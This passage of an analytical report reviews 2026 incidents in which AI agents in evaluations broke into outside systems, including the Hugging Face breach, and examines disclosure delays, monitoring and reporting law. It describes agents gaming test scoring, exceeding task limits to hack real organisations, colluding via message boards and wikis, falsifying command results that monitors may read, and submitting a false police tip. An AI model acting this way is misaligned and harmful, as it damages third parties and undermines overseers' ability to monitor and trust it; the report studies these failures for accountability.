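| Public statement, 21 July | Technical report, 26 August | 36 days |

The longest delays came before the breach, when a pause could still have prevented it. A faster halt on 19 July would have protected OpenAI's own secrets but would not have helped Hugging Face, which had ended the attack on its systems six days earlier.

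Containment continued after the first halt. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family and locked its weights, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. One of the 19 July intrusions came from a different internal model, whose agents found material earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. A company in this position needs a complete list of the model copies it is running, and has to remove what the agents leave behind as well as stop them.

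### OpenAI's public account

OpenAI caught an attack on its own systems, then connected it to the separate attack on Hugging Face with Hugging Face's help. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which a reader could easily take to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI called the July findings preliminary, and some of them changed. On 21 July it described the main model as a pre-release model. A week later it said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. It added that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. The first statement gave little idea of the problem's extent, since OpenAI's wider review eventually led it to notify more than 100 organisations.

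Critics wanted OpenAI to release more details, and to do so sooner. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, who called the first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes a media round table at which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions because the investigation was ongoing. The company promised a technical report but gave no date at that point.

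Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, welcomed the collaboration in OpenAI's statement. Four days later he asked for "radical transparency", as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. He wanted OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, and he asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. The August report largely met the first request. OpenAI had also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams wider access to its models for defensive work.

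The August report covers the agents much better than the people supervising them. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the June test continue, or who approved the restart on 7 July and on what evidence. OpenAI describes oversight by the board's Safety and Security Committee after it discovered the incident, but doesn't say whether the committee heard about the compromise of 5 July. OpenAI wrote that it was concentrating on technical lessons and still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing. The report therefore omits the part of a post-incident review that other companies could most easily apply to their own on-call teams.

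OpenAI also published two versions of its main admission on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have", and that weaknesses in how the company responded to and escalated warnings "contributed to this incident". The second version fits the record better, because responders had already connected the message board with the suspicious network activity by 27 June.

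### The review by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, to examine the agents' behaviour. The reviewers and OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July. The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. For example, it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private version had more than 100. The reviewers state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions other than what they note in the report.

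They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway, partly to help the group. Their main aim was to learn how OpenAI scored the test so that they could fool the scoring. They already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, so the attack gained them nothing. In OpenAI's first account, the agents broke in to get the solutions. The difference affects the remedy, because keeping answers off the internet would not stop an agent from trying to find out how it is scored.

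OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the reviewers saw came from 7 July onwards, and only one came from before the rebuild of 6 July. The period left out the training runs in which the agents first learned to communicate, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The seven agreed questions were about the agents and the test, and OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs were out of scope. So although the on-call decision of 27 June fell within the review period, nobody independent examined it.

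The visits also show how much a review depends on the data the company selects. During the first two visits, the reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the analysis, estimated that the reviewers had seen roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited them back to study about 1,300 transcripts, which covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but it could have declined, and the reviewers would have had to publish with the smaller set.

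The review had two other limits. The reviewers had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself powered about 5% of the agents. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

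On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air crashes. METR also wants more access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that investigators would need to search training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour and, ideally, retrain models without parts of that data to see what caused it. Investigating staff decisions would take far fewer resources, since it would mostly need interviews, alert records and messages between teams.

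### What OpenAI planned to change

In August, OpenAI said it would add a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Most of the changes correspond to a particular failure between May and July.

| Failure | Planned change | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders never learned what a team had seen in May | Unauthorised coordination between agents triggers escalation | Whether staff will report odd behaviour that no trigger describes |
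| On-call staff let the June test continue | For the most severe alerts, staff pause unless they can show that the alert is false | Whether the June alert would have counted as severe |
| Leaders repaired the service in July without knowing about the message board | The plan names the teams that must take part, including safety and security staff | Who passes on findings from earlier alerts |
| Tests resumed before anyone had explained the agents' behaviour | The plan specifies who may approve a restart | What evidence that person must see |
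| Halting the tests took more than five hours | New tools find and stop tests by type of agent or task | Whether they also find copies of a model in use elsewhere |

The new rules on who may stop work and who must join a response would probably have made the biggest difference, because OpenAI's staff had enough information to act before the breach. The least developed change is the one meant to preserve knowledge of earlier incidents. Three groups each dealt with part of the same problem over six weeks, and a rule about who must join the next response doesn't ensure that those people know about the last incident. A simple remedy would be a shared log of unexplained agent behaviour that responders had to search before they closed an alert or approved a restart.

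None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI needs the hardest tasks to tell whether a new model has improved, so it can't delete every unsolved one. It could check which ones are impossible and give agents an approved way to report that they are stuck. OpenAI is now training its models to recognise broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely.

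The agents had also worked without the standing instructions and other controls that OpenAI gives its products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's production set-up, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The company had left its safeguards off to measure the models' full abilities, but telling a model to stay within the task would not necessarily prevent OpenAI from measuring how well it can hack.

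Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Whether current monitoring would have prevented the breach

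OpenAI claims that its expanded monitors would have paged security staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the monitors it already had did not run on these tests and the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing.

But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour, so their success is weak evidence that they would catch the next one. The company also didn't publish how many harmless runs the improved monitors would flag.

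The warning might not have come very early either. If it had come about 30 hours before the first data left Hugging Face, the margin OpenAI later gave, the agents would already have had internet access for nearly two days. Staff would still have had time to prevent the breach if they stopped the tests promptly.

It is also unclear whether agents can falsify the records that monitors read. OpenAI writes that the agents' attempts to falsify their tool records did not affect the logs that its graders or monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had falsified the result of a command. These falsifications were small, obvious experiments, and the two accounts may refer to different logs. But if the monitors rely on the same transcripts that the reviewers read, a more careful agent could hide some of its actions from the monitors.

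The main uncertainty is whether staff would have acted on the alert. The cybersecurity tests never stopped for more than about two days after any of the warnings in May, June and July, so the new duty to pause is probably a more important change than the monitor.

OpenAI could test its monitors and on-call staff together. It could lock the monitors' settings, run them on a mix of a normal day's harmless activity and recorded incidents that nobody had used to improve the monitors, and send the resulting alerts to on-call staff who didn't know which were real.

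## Other incidents and how long disclosure took

OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach ten days after its agents began extracting data. For most of the other incidents that came to light in 2026, disclosure took months. Each delay can be divided up using four dates: when the event happened, when the company found it, when the company told those affected or the authorities, and when the public learned of it. A long gap between the first two dates suggests weak monitoring. Any delay after the company finds the incident is largely its own choice.

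### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

DSEWiki is a German-language site about software development that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the ten years before AI agents started posting there on 24 May 2026. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how agents working on timed research tasks used the site to share answers and ways around their restrictions. They wrote about 17,000 posts there and roughly 1,000 more on other sites. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting pages, and the agents created backups.

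Visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared on 21 June, browsing as a person would, and the edits stopped the next day. The Nightingale collective, the independent researchers who reconstructed the deleted pages, concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably found the agents and shut them down. This is the most natural explanation, though OpenAI has not said when it learned of the posts. If it is right, someone at OpenAI knew that agents were coordinating on an outside website six days before on-call staff let the June cybersecurity test continue.

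The public found out on 4 September, when the collective published its report. OpenAI confirmed the episode a day later. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Reuters account in which unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI's denial, as Nolan reports it, concerned only the company's lawyers. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one says the company refused to answer. The European Commission received a report about the wiki but would not say when.

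OpenAI explained that it had classified the episode as research. It treated the Hugging Face episode as a security incident, which has an established procedure for telling people, but it usually described misalignment in research publications and the documents that accompany new models. This explanation is plausible, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into existing European reporting categories either. But the site's moderator was dealing with thousands of unwanted posts, and OpenAI could have explained them in a short message without any new framework.

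The report also prompted other people to search. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported a dozen more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had posted messages or taken other unauthorised actions. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding more such sites, which they could do because wikis keep public edit histories. Nobody outside the companies could have found the next incident this way.

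### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, eastern Australian time, and retrieved non-public files after the portal denied it access to some information. It was still 18 June in the United States, so accounts differ on the date. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

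Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events after the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September. The email went to an address for members of the public to report security flaws, and agency staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

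The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. Anthony Albanese announced it at a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian time. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying that no personal information was believed to be involved "at this stage".

Disclosure took 97 days in all. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it, and the government was mostly responsible for the last 14. Officials had rated the incident as low impact. On 18 September, the agency's information security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Silence made sense while the portal was still exposed. After 15 September, the main remaining reason for it was that investigators were still checking what the agent had done, but that work would not have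 prevented a short statement.

The 29 days are harder to defend, because OpenAI had no trouble identifying the owner of a government website and had a team in Australia that could have made sure somebody senior read the message. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025, so it may find older cases.

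### Anthropic's three breaches, and a fourth

OpenAI's July statement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it told the two affected organisations it could reach, and on 30 July it published its account. Neither organisation had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated to April.

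All three happened in tests built by the contractor Irregular, whose machines had an internet connection that neither company knew about. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

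Anthropic considers these cases closer to operational failures than alignment failures. That is a fair account of how the models got online, since the company had told them they were offline. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four relevant runs that it was in a real system and carried on.

Nobody ordered the search for about three months, though it took only a day. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. SecurityWeek reports that the first search missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while compiling material for METR's outside review. That batch contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic disclosed the break-in on 9 September,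 after searching roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic might not have found it without having to give METR a complete set of records.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the test did not rely on a sealed environment as a safeguard.

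Google and Meta models were also involved in incidents during Irregular's tests. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies in May 2026 and calls this the first known case of its kind. Anthropic's January incident was earlier but became public only in September. The Meta case lacks firm dates, so it can't be used to compare delays. When several developers use the same contractor, a fault in its test environment can affect all of them, and the first developer to find the fault should warn the others immediately.

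### Visa applications and a false police tip

On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions*, about less serious behaviour. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic lists four types, including submitting forms the models should not have submitted and getting around restrictions on public data. Anthropic wrote that the cases it had identified "had minimal real-world impact". It did not name most of the affected organisations, some of which had asked not to be named.

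In one test, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model sometimes submitted the real form. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the State Department received one visa application this way in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, so nobody processed them. Anthropic discovered this batch of incidents in late September and told the department on 8 October.

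The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it told Philadelphia police, through a site about unsolved murders, that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched a description. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The model's instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms.

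A spam filter caught the AI model's false homicide tip before any investigator saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, and Anthropic didn't know about the tip for the first 72, so its main failing was in monitoring. But nine days is also a long time to leave a police force with false evidence about a murder. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This should prevent similar accidents, but it will also make the tests less like the work customers give the models.

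### Product failures of 2025

When a released product fails, users usually see the failure before the company understands it, so there is much less to conceal. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI recognised the problem by 27 April, began withdrawing the update the next day, and published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. In the longer one, OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off. It had launched the update anyway because results from its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy.

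Anthropic took longer to disclose three bugs that made Claude's answers worse. The first appeared on 5 August 2025 and the others in late August. The company couldn't at first distinguish users' complaints from ordinary variation, and it didn't open an investigation until late August. The review it published on 17 September explains each bug and why engineers were slow to find them. Anthropic's tests had not detected the decline that users described, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

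Both reviews explain why staff made their decisions, which OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident mostly does not. Companies probably find it easier to be candid about a model's flattery or garbled answers than about a break-in. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a frank account of what engineers knew and when is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

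xAI was fast but less thorough. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on X. The company restricted the bot and began deleting posts that day, and on 12 July it apologised and blamed outdated instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. It said little about who had approved the change or why no test had caught the effect. Two months earlier, after Grok kept raising "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, xAI had promised stricter review of changes to the bot's instructions and round-the-clock monitoring. Its quick explanation in May evidently did not fix the process.

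### Where the time went

The table gives Australian dates for the Medicare case. In the product failures, the people affected were mostly users, who learned of the failures when the public did.

| Case | Event | Company found it | Told those affected or authorities | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From 24 May 2026 | Unknown, probably by 21 June | Unknown | 4 September |
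| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Early Opus 4.6 break-in (Anthropic) | January 2026 | August | Unknown | 9 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April 2026 | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August 2026 | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
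| Three companies' systems (Google) | May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | By late September |
| Sycophantic ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 25 April 2025 | By 27 April | With the public | Within days, through use; full review 2 May |
| Claude quality bugs (Anthropic) | From 5 August 2025 | Late August | With the public | During August, through use; review 17 September |
| Grok's posts (xAI) | 8 July 2025 | 8 July | With the public | 8 July; explanation 12 July |

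The wiki posts, the Medicare breach, Anthropic's three break-ins and the police tip took between 83 and about 120 days to become public, for different reasons. Anthropic was unaware of its incidents for most of that time and told people within days of finding out. If OpenAI staff did find the wiki on 21 June, 75 of the 103 days came after they found it. For the Medicare breach, the share of the delay that came after discovery was between those two.

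None of the published accounts of the Medicare and Anthropic cases describes a monitor catching the agent in the act. The companies found these incidents by rereading old records, and most of the searches began because of the Hugging Face incident. Victims seldom noticed either. Hugging Face's security staff detected an intruder, but Services Australia and the organisations Anthropic first contacted were unaware of the incidents. A company therefore can't treat the absence of complaints as evidence that its agents have behaved properly.

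How long a company takes to disclose an incident after discovering it seems to depend heavily on how it classifies the event. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach the day after finding the link because it followed a security procedure, but it had no comparable procedure for the wiki. Workload may also have mattered. OpenAI was going through a huge number of records and had many more organisations to notify than Anthropic, which had three to contact in July, so Anthropic's three days and OpenAI's 29 are not directly comparable. But Anthropic sent its notices before it had finished investigating, which Kwon later said OpenAI should have done. A simple internal rule would cover most of these cases by requiring the company to notify the owner within a few days if an agent has entered or written to somebody else's system without permission, whatever the company calls the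 event.

### The cases nobody can count

The table includes only cases that somebody disclosed, which biases the comparison. Companies that search their records and publish what they find look worse than companies that do neither. Anthropic has five of the ten rows, partly because it searched its records. Outsiders find only incidents that leave public traces, such as the wiki posts, and the Medicare breach left none.

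Measured delays are also too short because the incidents that take longest to disclose aren't yet counted. Suppose ten incidents happen in August, and a company discloses five after two months and the other five after a year. Anyone who calculates the average delay in November will get two months, when the true average is seven. In early August 2026, for instance, the longest known delay for an Anthropic break-in was under four months, but the January case then roughly doubled it. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an AI expert interviewed by Reuters who suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed.

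On 26 September, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had got past monitors and guardrails. Mother Jones, summarising the report, notes that its sources are unnamed, most of the results are not public, and none of the incidents is known to have caused tangible harm. Many came from internal safety tests in which the companies allow such behaviour to study it.

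It is also unclear what the sources counted as one incident. The Hugging Face attack could be one incident or about 700, one for each agent that took part, so the figure can't show what share of incidents the companies disclose. The notices OpenAI sent are a better guide to how many outsiders its agents have affected. They went to more than 100 organisations, most of which have not been publicly identified.

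## What the law requires companies to report

Few of the incidents of 2026 clearly triggered a legal duty to report. Laws written for frontier AI companies mostly apply only once somebody has suffered serious harm, and the agents that entered other people's systems that year usually did much less damage. Older laws on investors, personal data and consumers cover some of the remaining cases. CNA concluded in a September 2026 explainer on US law that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour also causes a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule.

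### Two separate duties in the EU

Two articles of the EU AI Act require companies to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable models. They must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened.

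Both duties use the same definition of a serious incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not cover near misses. Under Article 73, a provider has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other serious incident. EU legislators have postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

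One event can require reports under both articles. If a supplier builds a high-risk medical system on a frontier AI company's model and a patient dies, the supplier may have to report the system under Article 73, and the AI company may have to report its model's role in the death under Article 55.

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. The Next Web reports that signatories have 5 days after becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code also sets deadlines of 2 days for incidents involving critical infrastructure and 10 days for a death. The first report can be short. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Together,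 the reports should cover the chain of events, the harm and its victims, the model involved, the company's response and the root cause.

The Code's cybersecurity category is the most relevant to misbehaving agents. It covers cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company, even if nobody is hurt. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025. Article 55 still requires it to report serious incidents without undue delay, but Meta has to work out for itself which breaches are serious incidents and how much delay is undue.

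The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reports go to officials, who must protect trade secrets, and the public may never see them.

### California's four triggers

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must report a critical safety incident, which means any of the following:

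- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack by a largely unsupervised model that seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

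Companies do not have to report the theft of a model's weights in itself, although a thief could remove the safeguards and cause harm months later. A loss of control that causes even a minor bodily injury must be reported, because the law sets no minimum severity.

Only the deception trigger can cover a near miss, and it leaves a lot of room for argument. An agent that hides a route to the company's model weights from the monitors has probably shown a material increase in catastrophic risk, while one that falsifies a log to hide a shortcut probably hasn't, even though it has also deceived its developer. The law doesn't define "material", so the company's lawyers have to decide how large an increase counts.

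The developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't need to know the cause and can amend the report later, which largely addresses the Frontier Model Forum's worry that early deadlines produce wrong explanations.

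Members of the public can also report incidents, so a victim who recognises a company's agent doesn't have to wait for the company to report it. The Office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public.

Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though officials can pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual summary with anonymised totals. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, but only from developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the act sets no fine for them if they fail to do so.

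Other parts of SB 53 may also bring an incident to officials' attention. Large developers must send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must not make materially misleading statements about that risk, and must follow their own safety frameworks. If a company promised in its framework to warn affected organisations within three days but took four weeks, the attorney general could fine it.

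### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. According to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), the act created an Office of AI Transparency within the state's Department of Financial Services. Sidhu and colleagues explain that an earlier version tied safety incidents to thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

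New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Since the definitions match, a company subject to both laws will in practice have to meet New York's deadline. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The auditors that Illinois' SB 315 requires from 2028 could compare a company's incident records with its filed reports and find events it failed to report. California's SB 53 gives no state agency a specific power to inspect those records. A report that satisfies California's law may not satisfy Illinois', so companies should check SB 315's definition of an incident and its reporting deadline.

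| Regime | What triggers a report | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | As under Article 55 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own; the Act applies |
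| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Set by member states |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services; another authority if life is at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident, as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
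| Illinois SB 315 | Set by its own definition | Set by the act | Set by the act | Set by the act |

### Older laws that can apply

US securities rules give listed companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once they decide that it is material to investors. CNA explains that the disclosure must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. Anthropic has had this duty since it listed its shares in November 2026. But the rule concerns incidents that endanger a company's own systems or the information on them. If Anthropic's agent broke into somebody else's server without damaging Anthropic's own systems or information, the rule might not apply to Anthropic, although a listed victim would have to consider whether to disclose the break-in.

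All 50 US states have laws on breaches of personal data. In general, the business that owns the data must notify the people affected, and a business that holds data for another must notify the owner. An AI company whose agent copies another firm's customer records fits neither role well. That firm would have to notify its customers, but it may not know about the breach until the AI company tells it. Healthcare and finance have additional federal rules. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation usually gives the organisation responsible for the data 72 hours to notify the regulator.

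The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue an AI company that hid a known security weakness or made false claims about its safeguards. This authority doesn't require a company to notify the FTC of every incident, but it makes a misleading public account risky. The Justice Department could also bring fraud or hacking charges if it could show that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed an agent's misconduct.

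### The Super Intelligence Force's demand

On 4 October 2026, President Trump created a group of federal officials to coordinate AI policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the group's leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office.

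Five days later, after Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force told Axios that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. According to Aydogan, it called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement. The following week, its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

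The Force has not publicly identified a law that requires disclosure, and probably no law covers every incident it wants disclosed. In September, CNA found no general federal duty to disclose, and Congress had not created one since. A president can direct federal agencies but can't normally create a new duty for private companies by announcing a task force. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes Democratic Senator Mark Warner as saying "we still do not know what authority this new role will have". Trump had said that existing criminal and civil law was enough to deal with bad conduct.

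A company would still be unwise to ignore the demand, because Ferguson's agency can investigate the company and Michael's department can decide not to buy its products. According to Reason, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026 after the company refused a government demand about its models' outputs. The Justice Department has also set up a task force to organise AI cases. The task force will write guidance on prosecutions and on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors may come to count a prompt report in a company's favour, but that would not be a rule setting out when the company must report.

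The Force began designing a process after it had made the demand. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter and assigned Michael to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Stan reports that the charter gave the government 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle its approach. According to a White House account cited by Bloomberg, no one at the meeting discussed new laws or rules.

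Hoefer points out that the Force's planned system is broader than the voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published the next day. A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, would go into the Force's system but would not be a control incident, because somebody directed the model. The process therefore needs to record who or what caused each event. Otherwise, officials will have trouble telling attacks on models from misbehaviour by models.

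Under the agencies' ninth practice, as The Vanguard USA describes it, companies should meet any existing legal duties, including those to report cyber incidents to CISA, and voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. NIST's centre may have trouble using these details. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) reported in November that the centre had a $10 million annual budget and no permanent head, and had stopped publishing its research. Former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, which could give the centre more influence but also make its findings less independent.

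On 4 November, Michael promised to set out "in the next week or two" all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI developers, according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. The list would be useful because it would have to include any law that supports the October demand. It does not appear to have been published by early December.

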